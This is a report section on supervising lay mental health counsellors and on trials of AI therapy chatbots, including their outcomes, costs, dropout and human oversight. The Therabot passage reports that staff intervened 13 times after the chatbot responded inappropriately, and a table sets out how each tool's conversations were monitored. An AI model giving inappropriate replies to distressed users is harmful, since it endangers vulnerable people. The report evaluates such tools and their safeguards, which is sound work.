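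Programmes in Goa had counsellors rate one another. In the method described in *Scaling up the task-sharing of psychological therapies*, the counsellor, her peers and a clinical expert all listen to the same recorded session and score its quality on the same scale. The mothers who delivered Thinking Healthy in Goa did a version of this every month. "If we have missed something during the session, we learn about it," one of them says in *Mother-to-mother therapy in India and Pakistan*.

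Peer rating lets experts supervise more counsellors but does not replace them. For the Goa trial of Thinking Healthy, the plan was for experts to rate 5% of all recorded sessions, chosen to cover every peer (*The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the peer-delivered Thinking Healthy Programme*). Women in Pakistan did not accept recording, so supervisors there relied on group meetings and field visits. Project MIND spread expertise differently, by having a psychologist supervise a counsellor with a four-year degree, who supervised the lay counsellors.

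### ENACT, EQUIP and harmful behaviour

Many programmes use the ENACT (Enhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic Factors) scale to decide whether a counsellor is good enough. It rates skills that most talking treatments share, such as showing empathy, explaining confidentiality and asking about self-harm. WHO and UNICEF offer it on EQUIP (Ensuring Quality in Psychological Support), a free online platform with tests, role-play scripts and training materials.

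In an ENACT test, the counsellor talks with an actor for 10 or 15 minutes while a rater watches. The actor works in prompts on difficult subjects. In the test that Hemmo and colleagues ran, one was "There are moments when I think about killing myself." The EQUIP version has 15 skills, and for each of them the rater ticks off specific behaviours and assigns one of four levels:

- **Level 1:** at least one unhelpful or potentially harmful behaviour
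- **Level 2:** no harmful behaviour, but some or all of the basic ones missing
- **Level 3:** all the basic behaviours
- **Level 4:** all the basic behaviours and at least one advanced one

A single harmful behaviour puts the counsellor at level 1 for that skill, however well she did otherwise. Examples include interrupting clients, criticising their concerns, forcing them to describe emotions, belittling their ways of coping, and telling them not to involve their family in any way. Lecturing a client on religious or legal reasons against self-harm also counts. Experts assign this level by judging a conversation with an actor, so it indicates a risk to patients rather than observed harm.

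Such behaviour is common among untrained people. In *A mixed methods evaluation of a World Health Organization competency-based training package*, Pedersen, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) tested 150 nurses, obstetricians, community health workers and students in Nepal, Peru and Uganda before and after about 20 hours of training. None had worked in mental health. Before training, 98% scored at level 1 on at least one skill, and the average trainee scored at level 1 on three.

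Trainees did worst at assessing the risk of harm. Before training, 94% scored at level 1, meaning they did harm in the role play, and 30% still scored at that level afterwards. Only 6% became competent (level 3 or 4), so almost two thirds avoided doing harm but still lacked the basic skill. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from taking the same kind of test twice.

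Experience does not fully solve this problem. Hemmo and colleagues tested 13 helpers who had delivered Problem Management Plus for about a year and a half. The helpers were competent on 95% of the items specific to that programme but only 65% of the general ENACT items, where they had no manual to follow. When the actor mentioned suicide, no more than seven asked about things that raised or lowered the risk, only one proposed a safety plan, and one gave a religious lecture. All 13 had regularly practised a plan for responding to suicidal thoughts. Hemmo and colleagues suggest that helpers rarely use this skill because programmes usually screen out people at high risk.

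*Development of a scoring system for non-specialist ratings of clinical competence* proposes that programmes could require full competence in handling risk as a minimum for practice. Nearly all the trainees Pedersen and colleagues tested would not meet this requirement. Some evaluations do not assess how counsellors handle risk. For example, *Using technology to scale-up training and supervision of community health workers*, a trial in Pakistan, dropped ENACT's items on confidentiality and risk because they were "more clinical".

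### When support is thin

Between 2009 and 2012, before its large trial, the Friendship Bench lost the nurse and the psychologist who had supervised its health workers, and its psychiatrist began to visit monthly instead of weekly, according to Abas and colleagues. A volunteer counsellor took over as supervisor in 2010. The number of patients still rose from 462 in 2010 to 728 in 2014, though almost half of all patients came only once.

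The health workers referred 8% of patients to the psychiatrist in a 2007 pilot study, but in 2013 they did so in only 0.6% of visits (four of 656). In more than a third of the 2013 visits, they asked their supervisor for advice or further assessment. Abas et al. think good support from colleagues may explain the drop. The psychiatrist came once a month and may also have been hard to reach, or the health workers may have been missing severe cases. The records cover only about half of the 2013 visits and don't show why referrals fell.

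After years of experience, these lay counsellors still needed weekly supervision, and their supervisor had nobody to supervise her. They also wanted training on suicide, and one was afraid of doing something that "lands me in jail" if a client died.

The phrase "task dumping" comes from Project MIND, where counsellors were well supported. Jacobs and colleagues interviewed 18 of them, who valued the weekly supervision and mostly wanted more of it. Eight had been unemployed before the project hired them. The other ten already worked at the clinics and had to fit hour-long counselling sessions around their existing duties. Many of these ten felt that managers were dumping work on them. One said, "your targets are increasing, but money wise it is not increasing." All ten struggled to keep their supervision appointments because other patients were waiting. Even when a programme pays for supervision,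 counsellors in a busy clinic can miss much of it.

In Khayelitsha, supervision was close, but quality still varied. Munodawafa and colleagues scored how faithfully each of the six counsellors followed the manual, and the results ranged from 55% to 70%. The counsellor with the least schooling scored highest, and 23 of her 35 clients completed six sessions, compared with 9 of 35 for the lowest-scoring counsellor. Overall, fewer than half of the women completed six sessions. The fidelity scores are rough because they come from one client per counsellor and the main rater was also the counsellors' supervisor.

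Outside well-funded trials, the support counsellors get is often unclear. Kasujja and colleagues found 18 studies from five East African countries, in which training lasted from eight hours to several weeks. Supervision ranged from a team member on hand at every session to arrangements the studies did not describe. In Somaliland, psychologists supervised lay leaders through a weekly WhatsApp chat, and the leaders delivered the treatment as intended. In many programmes, supervisors did this work on top of their clinical duties, without extra funding or time.

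### Does supervision itself help patients?

The direct evidence that supervision makes lay counsellors more competent is weaker than the consensus suggests. Almost everyone in the field believes that it does, and *Global mental health and psychosocial support programming*, an expert review, calls supervised practice followed by ongoing supervision the most essential part of building competence.

The best evidence for supervision concerns its effect on what counsellors do. Murray and colleagues cite two reviews, mostly of studies in the United States and Europe, which found that therapists rarely reach an acceptable standard after training unless supervision continues. In another study they cite, the amount of supervision predicted competence better than the type of training did. Those therapists were mostly professionals, and lay counsellors may well need supervision more.

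It is less certain that better-supervised counsellors have healthier patients. Trials of lay counselling typically compare a package of selection, training, treatment and supervision with usual care, so they can't show how much any one part contributes. Kasujja and colleagues found that studies rarely evaluated supervision separately. Comparing programmes doesn't help much either, because those with the best supervision also tend to have research money and motivated staff. Besides, Shahmalak and colleagues found that almost none of the ten studies they reviewed described what happened in supervision. A trial in Pakistan randomly assigned health workers to different forms of training and supervision, but its main outcome was the workers' ENACT score, not the symptoms of the women they visited.

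Supervision is clearly not enough to ensure that lay counselling reduces depression. AFFIRM had weekly meetings and recorded sessions, and the peers in Goa rated one another's work, yet both trials found almost no effect on depression.

A better test would give all counsellors the same training, manual and emergency contact, and randomly vary how often someone reviews their sessions. Without such trials, nobody can say whether patients would do worse with an unsupervised counsellor, or by how much. The argument for supervising how counsellors handle risk is stronger than that for supervising their technique, because role plays have directly shown trained helpers mishandling talk of suicide.

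### Which functions carry over to software

Supervisors spent part of their time on the counsellors' own wellbeing. Project MIND's weekly meetings began with a debriefing about work and home, and three of the six Khayelitsha counsellors said their clients' troubles reminded them of their own. Using a chatbot would save this part of supervisors' time.

Drift from the method can be helpful or harmful, and a good supervisor can tell which. Half of the Khayelitsha counsellors admitted leaving the manual when a client did not understand it, and the Zambian question about God was not in the manual either. A scripted chatbot does not drift, but a generative one can drift in helpful or harmful ways. A counsellor's bad habit affects only her own clients, whereas a fault in a chatbot can affect everyone who uses it.

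| Function of supervision | How lay counselling programmes did it | Does it apply to software? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catching errors | Observed sessions, rated recordings, symptom checks | Yes, and one error can reach many more people |
| Preventing drift from the method | Checklists, role plays, refresher training | Little for scripted tools, fully for generative ones |
| Handling risk | Safety plans, a supervisor on call, access to a specialist | Yes, because software cannot visit, examine or admit anyone |
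| Supporting the worker | Debriefing, peer groups, outside counselling | No |
| Assigning responsibility | A supervisor who decides who may practise and takes over difficult cases | Yes, and it has to rest with a person or an organisation |

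## How well do AI tools work without a therapist?

Most trials of generative AI tools have found that users become less depressed than people who get nothing, and in the largest trial the benefit was about as big as that of lay counselling. But in several trials, staff read users' conversations with the tool and stepped in when something went wrong, much as supervisors do for lay counsellors.

### The Mexican trial

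The most relevant trial for poorer countries took place in Mexico. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested Mindsurf, a commercial app whose chatbot draws on cognitive behavioural therapy. The chatbot converses with users and directs them to the app's guided exercises, mood diary and self-assessments. The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram for women aged 18 to 50 with at least mild distress, no postgraduate education and a household income below about $1,435 a month. Of the 1,964 women who joined in 2025, a random half got free access immediately, and the others had to wait six months.

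The women answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, stress and well-being after one, two and six months. Those with the app scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations (SD) better than those without it on an index of all four. The benefit was 0.31 SD after one month and 0.25 SD after six, a decline that could be due to chance.

| Average over the three surveys | With the app | Without the app |
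| --- | --- | --- |
| At least moderate depression (PHQ-8 of 10 or more) | 50% | 62% |
| Severe depression (PHQ-8 of 20 or more) | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| At least moderate anxiety (GAD-7 of 10 or more) | 34% | 43% |
| Severe anxiety (GAD-7 of 15 or more) | 14.0% | 16.1% |
| Saw a psychologist, psychiatrist or therapist in the past month | 20% | 15% |

The drop in severe cases is reassuring, because a chatbot could improve the average while making some desperate people much worse. There was no sign of this in the trial, although it can't rule out harm to a few individuals. The PHQ-8 has no question about suicidal thoughts, so the trial doesn't show whether they became more or less common.

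The average difference in depression was 1.6 points on the PHQ-8. About eight women had to get the app for one fewer to have at least moderate depression, and half of the women with the app were still at least moderately depressed. In stepped care, these women would move on to more intensive treatment, which isn't available when the app is the only provider.

Women who had the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night, exercised slightly more, felt less lonely and missed 16% fewer days of work. Before seeing the results, a panel that included economists and mental health experts had predicted a mental health gain of 0.12 SD after two months, less than half the gain measured in the trial.

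The women entered the trial with mild to severe distress on the PHQ-4, a four-question screen for depression and anxiety. The gain on the index was 0.21 SD for women with mild distress, 0.42 SD for those with moderate distress and 0.28 SD for those with severe distress. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the women who started worst off gained the most, so it is unclear who benefits most. Still, all three groups improved, so the average gain doesn't come only from women with mild distress.

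### Four hours of use

Most women soon stopped using the app. Of those with access, 82% opened it in the first week, 56% in the fourth, 36% in the eighth and 10% in the last. Even women with access for the full six months used it for an average of about four hours in total.

Most of the benefit in this trial lasted after use of the app fell, though developers and funders often treat falling use as a sign of failure. To test whether longer use would help more, Angelucci and colleagues extended access after three months for a randomly chosen half of the women who had the app. These women used it for 68 minutes more than the others, but their mental health was no better at six months. The women who used the app most didn't gain the most either.

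The researchers' explanation is that people pick up useful habits early and then no longer need the app. This is plausible, since women with access reported doing more breathing exercises, keeping more regular sleep routines and writing more about their feelings, all of which the app recommends. But the second experiment began when most women had already lost interest, so it tested whether more of the same app helps people who have mostly stopped using it. It doesn't show that a few hours are always enough.

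A decline in use is more worrying when nobody else is looking after the user. A woman who stops because she feels better looks the same in the company's data as one who stops because she can no longer get out of bed. The researchers in Mexico surveyed both kinds of user. An app on its own would have to contact people who had stopped using it to find out why, and some of them would not reply.

### Psychotherapy and cost

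In Mexico, women with the app were more likely to see a therapist than women without it, contrary to the common worry that a cheap chatbot will keep people from seeing one. Across the three surveys, 15% of the women without the app had seen a therapist in the past month, compared with about 20% of those with it, a 35% increase. The gap grew from 3 percentage points after one month to 8 after six, and it came mainly from women who had started with moderate or severe distress.

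Mindsurf can refer users to online therapists, but only four women contacted one through the app. Angelucci and colleagues think therapy attendance rose because the app made symptoms more manageable, which made it easier to find a therapist and attend. They estimate that the extra therapy explains at most 5% of the improvement in mental health, which supports the claim that the app works without a therapist. But the rise in attendance depended on therapists being available, so people in a district without any could not have gotten the extra therapy.

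Mindsurf's maker sells it mostly to institutions, for roughly $1 per user per month when many people use it, or about $6 for six months. The researchers estimate that the reduction in missed work alone was worth $35 per woman at Mexico's minimum wage, almost six times the cost.

They also calculate that total benefits exceed costs by about 400 to one. Nearly all of this comes from valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000, far more than a poor country's health ministry could pay. A ministry would care more about the cost of gaining such a year, which is about $250 under their assumptions. That is probably too low, because they count every woman who falls below the cut-off for moderate depression as free of its burden, when some may have moved only from a score of 10 to 9. They also leave out the cost of phones, mobile data and finding users.

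The Mindsurf app had the lowest cost per person of the programmes compared, and the most expensive cost $1,189 per person. But improving mental health by 0.1 standard deviations for a month cost $0.37 with Mindsurf and $0.03 with the most cost-effective programme, presumably because that programme's effects lasted longer.

### How far the Mexican result reaches

Mexico has about one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, ten times as many as the median low-income country, and 81% of Mexicans have both internet access and a mobile phone. The women in the trial also had advantages that many Mexicans lack. They all used social media, about 63% had some education beyond secondary school, and 31% had seen a therapist in the past year. A woman who has already had therapy may find it easier to follow a chatbot's exercises than someone who has never heard of them.

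To protect the women's privacy, Angelucci and colleagues did not see their conversations with the chatbot, so they can't say how often it gave poor advice or which conversations helped. They also didn't test the chatbot separately from the rest of the app. The audio exercises, mood diary and self-assessments may have produced part of the benefit, perhaps most of it. This matters for a ministry because recorded exercises are easier to check than a chatbot, and their content doesn't change.

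The trial is stronger than most in other ways. The researchers declare no financial ties to the company. The trial's public registration, *Digital Mental Health Care* (2025), lists the same four questionnaires as the main outcomes, so the researchers probably did not choose them afterwards because the results looked good. At six months, 82% of the women answered the survey, and the response rate was almost the same in both groups.

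### Therabot and clinical depression

The best-known trial of people with clinical levels of illness tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 US adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for the first four weeks. For the next four weeks it sent no prompts, but users could still start conversations themselves.

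Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reported that Therabot users' symptoms of depression fell by 51%. This figure leaves out the change in the waiting-list group. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the trial, reports that after eight weeks the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group. More than half of the improvement among Therabot users would therefore probably have happened without the chatbot.

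The remaining 3.7 points are still a substantial benefit, more than twice the difference in Mexico. Therabot users also had clearly larger improvements in anxiety and in worries about their weight. They used the app for an average of six hours, longer than the Mexican women used Mindsurf in six months. However, Therabot was an addition to existing treatment for about 27% of the participants, and around 60% had a university degree.

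### Against psychologists and against ChatGPT

Two trials compared an AI tool with something other than no treatment. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani and colleagues (2026) studied Kai, a chatbot used through ordinary messaging apps. They assigned 995 university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weekly group sessions with a licensed psychologist, or a waiting list. According to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Kai reduced GAD-7 anxiety scores by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. It reduced depression more than the waiting list and about as much as group therapy.

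Kai's lead over the therapy groups does not establish that it treats anxiety better than a psychologist, or even that it could match a therapy that works. If Kai beat the therapy groups and the waiting list by the same margin, the therapy groups did no better on anxiety than the waiting list. They may have failed because the students had only mild to moderate distress, or because, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, the trial took place during a long period of national stress. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, describes a planned second experiment with individual therapy, which should be a harder test.

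Kai had no effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Its users also became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy, the opposite of what happened in Mexico. Intending to see a therapist is different from seeing one, and the Israeli students were less distressed to begin with. Still, the two results suggest that an AI tool can make people more or less likely to seek human care, depending on the tool and its users.

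In an earlier trial of the scripted chatbot Woebot, depression outcomes after four weeks were no worse with the chatbot than with a clinician-led group. But *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review of such tools, found no significance tests in the published results, so this is weak evidence.

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta (2026) asked whether a purpose-built tool is better than a general one. In this pilot trial, 44 adults used ChatMind, which leads people through structured sessions on solving their problems. Another 60 talked with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 got nothing. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have three sessions a week for three weeks.

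Depression scores (PHQ-9) fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no treatment, or 0.47 and 0.44 SD. Neither chatbot clearly reduced anxiety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, similarly reports consistent short-term improvement in depression but mixed results for anxiety.

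The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. The true difference in depression could plausibly be as large as 0.46 SD in favour of ChatMind or 0.39 SD in favour of ChatGPT. But the trial doesn't support the common assumption that a chatbot built for therapy works better than a general one. More people completed all their sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format. Unlike trials of lay counsellors, trials of AI tools go out of date as models are replaced, and newer models have already replaced GPT-4o, which ChatGPT mainly ran on during this trial.

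None of these trials compared an AI tool with a lay counsellor, which would be the most useful comparison for many poor countries. In an indirect comparison, Mindsurf reduced depression by about 0.3 SD, close to the 0.32 SD that Karyotaki and colleagues found for non-specialist counsellors. In other trials, Angelucci and colleagues found gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD among women in Mexico and India after five sessions of group therapy led by lay workers.

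But these similar numbers probably make the app look better than it is. In most of the trials in Karyotaki and colleagues' analysis, the comparison groups received some extra care, whereas the Mexican comparison group was only promised future access. If both sets of trials had used the same kind of comparison group, the counsellors might well have done better than the app.

### Waiting lists and expectations

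In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 US adults who used Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. All had at least moderate depression or anxiety at the start. After ten weeks, their depression scores had fallen by an average of 0.93 SD, three times the effect in Mexico. Many of them would probably have improved without Ash, but the study can't show how many because it had no comparison group. Despite this average improvement, the researchers classed 57% of participants as non-responders.

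A waiting list solves that problem but tends to inflate the apparent benefit. People on the list may rate their mood lower because they are disappointed, and may put off looking for help elsewhere because they have been promised treatment. People who get the app expect to feel better, which can itself improve their mood.

Placebo effects could be large. Hull and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.28 SD for digital treatments, and Mindsurf's average benefit was 0.29 SD. If the estimate describes the gain from a sham app over no treatment, expectation alone could account for much of Mindsurf's benefit in Mexico. Expectation would also explain why women who used the app more did not gain more, but an equally good explanation is that they learned the useful parts early.

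Angelucci and colleagues checked whether the women were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Women who tended to present themselves in a good light reported no larger benefits than others, and telling some women the study's main hypothesis made no difference. These results make exaggeration less likely, but hope may still have made the women feel better. To test that, researchers would need to give the comparison group a convincing app without the active parts. Mindsurf's free version, which has only the mood diary, might have worked.

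People with no other care can benefit from a chatbot even if they feel better only because they expect it to help. But that would weaken the case for choosing a chatbot, because a simpler and safer app could raise the same expectations.

Comparing an app with a waiting list does not guarantee a good result. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI app called Flourish to some of 486 US college students for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. The app improved positive mood and the sense of belonging and reduced loneliness, but it made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or stress. The students had not been selected for distress, so many had little room to improve, and the app aimed to build wellbeing rather than treat illness. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat "improves wellbeing" on an app's website as evidence that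 it treats depression.

Company involvement is another reason for caution. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, and employees of the companies that make Ash and Flourish helped write the studies of those tools. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that two of Therabot's developers have founded a company to bring it to users. These ties don't make the results wrong, but the Mexican trial deserves extra weight because its researchers had no product to sell.

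### Dropout and short follow-up

"Dropout" can mean that people stop using a tool or that they stop answering the researchers' questions. The second is a bigger problem for a trial because, if people who get worse are more likely to stop answering, the average result among those who remain looks too good. Most of the Mexican women stopped using Mindsurf, but the researchers still knew how they were doing. Therabot's trial lost only seven of its 210 participants.

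The ChatMind trial lost many more participants. Its text gives a completion rate of 60% to 65% in each group for the final survey, but its table of participants lists about half as dropouts. Kuta found that people with a favourable attitude to AI were more likely to stay, and there were signs that those whose depression interfered most with their lives were more likely to leave. The results therefore over-represent people who already liked the idea. Kai's trial also lost many students by its three-month follow-up.

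Most trials were also short. ChatMind's lasted three weeks, Flourish's six and Therabot's eight. In a review of older studies of AI-based tools, cited by Angelucci and colleagues, the median study had 148 participants and lasted four weeks. Depression often returns, so an improvement at week four may not last a year. Hull and colleagues followed people for up to a year and found that their average scores stayed low, but only 35% used Ash at all in the second half of the year, and the study had no comparison group.

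Six months is therefore the longest period over which any of these trials compared people with and without an AI tool. Many trials of lay counselling also stopped at six months. But a lay counsellor usually works in a community for years and may see a former client again, whereas an app cannot detect that a woman is unwell after she has deleted it.

### Who was reading the conversations?

None of these tools had a therapist delivering the treatment, but most had people in the background.

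| Tool | Who read conversations | What happened in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therabot | Study staff read every reply after it had gone out | A button to call emergency services or a crisis line; staff contacted the user |
| Mindsurf | Professionals read some chats, including ones the software had flagged | The chatbot suggested a helpline, an emergency number or the user's own emergency contact; follow-up in some cases |
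| Kai | Clinical professionals monitored the system | Escalation to a human when needed |
| Ash | Clinicians read flagged sessions | The app directed users to crisis services |
| ChatMind | Nobody, as far as Kuta describes | Automatic referral to national helplines |
| ChatGPT, in the same trial | Nobody, as far as Kuta describes | ChatGPT's own safeguards |

Therabot had the closest supervision. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, personally monitored all the messages. Staff read the replies only after users had received them, so they could correct a bad answer but not prevent it. The Mental Elf reports that staff intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times because Therabot had responded inappropriately. That is 28 interventions for 106 users in eight weeks, or about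 one for every four users.

These numbers are low enough for a study team to handle but high for a health system. If all 15,000 people with major depression in a low-income district of 500,000 used a chatbot and needed help as often as Therabot's users did, the district's five or six specialised workers would have to step in for safety reasons about 2,100 times in eight weeks, or some 265 times a week. To find those cases, they would also have to read nearly four million user messages. The rate could be quite different among other people or with a newer model, but it would have to be many times lower for such a small team to cope.

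Software can do the first review of session transcripts. In the Ash study, it flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, about 1%, and clinicians agreed that all 76 showed a possible crisis and that Ash had responded correctly. They also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions and found no missed crises. This is encouraging, but a check of that size could still miss a failure that occurs once in 500 sessions. At Ash's early rate of about three sessions per user a week, 15,000 users would still generate more than 450 flagged sessions a week for people to read. A company could hire readers in another city, but they could not visit users in person.

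Angelucci and colleagues describe Mindsurf's safeguards but not how often anyone used them, so it is unclear how often, if ever, the women in their trial needed human help. A health ministry that wanted to copy the programme would not know how many staff to budget for. Future trials should report how often safeguards are used, since this determines whether a tool can work without staff.

The ChatMind trial comes closest to testing AI on its own, because nobody seems to have read the conversations of the 104 people who used ChatMind or ChatGPT. Kuta reports no safety incidents, but the trial was far too small to detect rare harms. It also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, lasted three weeks and lost contact with more than a third of its participants.

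The researchers do not think their tools are ready to work alone. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial with Jacobson, said in 2025 that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. In July 2026, Dartmouth reported that more trials of Therabot were under way or about to begin in clinical settings, and that the team was still calling for clinicians to oversee such tools. Shoshani has also argued that clinical professionals should constantly monitor them. These researchers have good reason to be proud of their results, so their caution deserves some weight. But they work in countries where clinicians are available, and their advice does not settle what to do where there are none.

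Having staff behind the scenes is different from having a helper whom users expect to hear from. *A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* reports a trial in Jordan in which every participant was due to receive five short support calls, so the results don't show what a chatbot can do alone.

### Which people the trials covered

The best evidence is for women with mild to severe distress who have a smartphone, read easily and live in a middle-income country. For people with clinical depression or generalised anxiety, the evidence comes mainly from a closely supervised trial of Therabot in well-educated Americans. The other controlled trials mostly involved students or people who were not looking for treatment. Men were a minority in most of the studies, and the youngest participants were 18.

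The Ash study excluded anyone with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. Its researchers assessed 845 people, and 546 did not meet the clinical criteria, because their symptoms were too mild or because they needed more care than an app could give. An app that anyone can download doesn't screen people this way unless its makers build that in, and if it turns people away in a district without a clinic, they go untreated.

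Hardly any of this research involved people from low-income countries. *Assessing the Impact of AI Conversational Agents on the Mental Health* (Wang, Sahab and colleagues, 2024) tested three chatbots that ran on GPT-4: a standard version, one with extra instructions and one designed to show more empathy. Sixty Afghan women each talked with one of the chatbots for an hour, and the researchers measured their well-being and their confidence in their own abilities. Because every woman talked with a chatbot, the experiment could not show whether any version was better than nothing. An hour is also far too short to treat depression. Sahab and three colleagues have since published a pilot randomised trial with Afghan women in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025).

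A farmer with a PHQ-9 score of 14 would probably have been distressed enough to join the Mexican trial, but she would also have needed to see an advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, complete several online surveys, and read and write comfortably in Spanish. A trial for people like her would have to recruit in villages, offer spoken conversations in local languages, and include people who share a phone with their family.

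## How much does a little human contact add?

In guided self-help, software delivers the treatment and a trained helper calls or writes for a few minutes a week. Unguided self-help is the same programme without the helper. In trials for depression, the helper adds a small benefit on average and a larger one for people who were more depressed at the start, though the difference between guided and unguided treatment seems to fade within months. Most of this evidence comes from programmes that could not hold a conversation.

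### STARS in Jordan

WHO developed STARS (Scalable Technology for Adolescents and youth to Reduce Stress) for young people in places with few services. Its chatbot, named Salam in Jordan, uses no AI. *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention* explains that users pick their replies from a menu, which gives them a feeling of choice, but they all get the same content. The chatbot teaches them to breathe slowly, get active again, solve problems and answer harsh thoughts about themselves, in ten sessions of 20 to 25 minutes.

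A helper without mental health qualifications phones each user for 15 minutes once a week for five weeks, a total of at most 75 minutes. The helpers encourage users, explain anything unclear and help them practise the skills, but do not give therapy (Dardas, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026, *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health*).

The trial enrolled 344 people aged 18 to 21, including Syrian refugees. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Effectiveness of a guided mental health chatbot for youth living in Jordan* (2023), required at least moderate distress on a ten-question scale. People without a phone or computer could join if they were willing to use one at a participating centre. The researchers excluded anyone at imminent risk of suicide and told them about other services. Both the STARS group and the comparison group received enhanced usual care, which consisted of basic information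 about depression and anxiety and a list of organisations offering help.

*A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents* reports that, three months after treatment, the STARS group had improved more than the comparison group by 0.70 SD on anxiety and 0.61 SD on depression. People with more severe symptoms benefited about as much as the others. Participants completed an average of 7.4 of the ten lessons. They answered about four of the five calls on average, according to *Effectiveness of a self-help chatbot for conflict-affected youth*, a summary by Elrha, the trial's funder.

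The effect on depression is about twice the size of Mindsurf's in Mexico. The calls could explain the difference, but so could the participants' age. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, which pools ten comparisons, found an effect on depression of 0.58 SD in younger adults and 0.17 SD in middle-aged ones.

Everyone who got the chatbot was also scheduled to receive the calls, so we can't separate their effects. The chatbot may have produced nearly all the benefit, or people may have done the lessons only because someone was going to ask about them. Comparing participants who answered many calls with those who answered few would not tell us which, since people who pick up the phone are probably more motivated in other ways. The trial needed a third group that got the chatbot without the calls.

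WHO is running a second trial in Lithuania and plans to release STARS if the results are good. If a ministry then used the chatbot but cut back on the helpers to save money, it would be offering a treatment that the Jordanian trial did not test.

### Step-by-Step in Lebanon and India

Over five sessions, WHO's older programme, Step-by-Step, tells an illustrated story about a person seeking help for depression and teaches behavioural activation. *Effects of a WHO-guided digital health intervention for depression in Syrian refugees* (Cuijpers, Heim and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 569 displaced Syrians in Lebanon who had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more and trouble functioning in daily life.

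The helpers had a background in psychology or health but had never delivered mental health care. They trained for five days, passed a competency test and had weekly group supervision from a clinical psychologist. In an introductory call, they made an "oral contract" with each participant to respond to messages and keep up with the sessions, according to *Feasibility and uptake of a digital mental health intervention for depression*. They then spent up to 15 minutes a week on each person, by phone or message. They gave encouragement, fixed technical problems and referred anyone at high risk of suicide or abuse.

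At the end of treatment, the Step-by-Step group scored 2.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the group given enhanced usual care, an effect of 0.48 SD. About 37% of the Step-by-Step group had at least halved their score, compared with 13% of the usual-care group. The effect was still there three months later.

Even with a helper, only 32% of participants finished all five sessions, and 28% did not finish the introduction. By the three-month follow-up, 59% of the treatment group and 47% of the comparison group had stopped answering the researchers, so the results depend heavily on statistical estimates for the missing people. Cuijpers and colleagues calculated that, under extreme assumptions about who had gone missing, the benefit at the end of treatment could range from 0.9 points, which could be due to chance, to 4.8 points. Step-by-Step probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

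*Evaluating the Effectiveness of an E-Mental Health Intervention* describes a parallel trial of the same size, planned for Lebanese citizens and other residents. Both trials compared the guided programme with enhanced usual care, so neither can separate the helper's effect from that of the programme itself.

Kaya Guides, a charity, has adapted Step-by-Step for WhatsApp in India, with videos in Hindi and a weekly 15-minute call. It ran a pilot with 103 people and reported that 72% of those who completed the programme had at least halved their PHQ-9 score. The pilot had no comparison group, and only 25 people answered the final questionnaire. So 18 people are known to have improved this much, or 17% of those who started, close to the 13% in the Lebanese comparison group. Others may have improved without reporting it, but the number is unknown.

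Kaya Guides counted 27% of participants as completers, and 36% attended at least four calls. Of the participants its staff interviewed, 57% said the calls were the best part. The staff also cite an industry view that fewer than 1% of people keep using a mental health app after the first month. They concede that the comparison is unfair, because app companies start counting earlier and seldom screen their users, so it is only weak evidence that the calls kept people in the programme.

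The pilot cost about $96 per participant, including all the charity's expenses, and Kaya Guides expected this to fall to about $31 with 10,000 participants. Mindsurf costs about $6 for six months. Calls are expensive compared with software, but they take far less labour than therapy. A helper who spends 20 hours a week on calls, 45 weeks a year, could give 720 people 75 minutes each. All five or six specialised workers in a low-income district of 500,000 could together give about the same number of people eight sessions each. Reaching all 15,000 people with depression in that district within a year would take about 21 such helpers, plus supervisors and some allowance for missed calls.

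### Guided against unguided programmes

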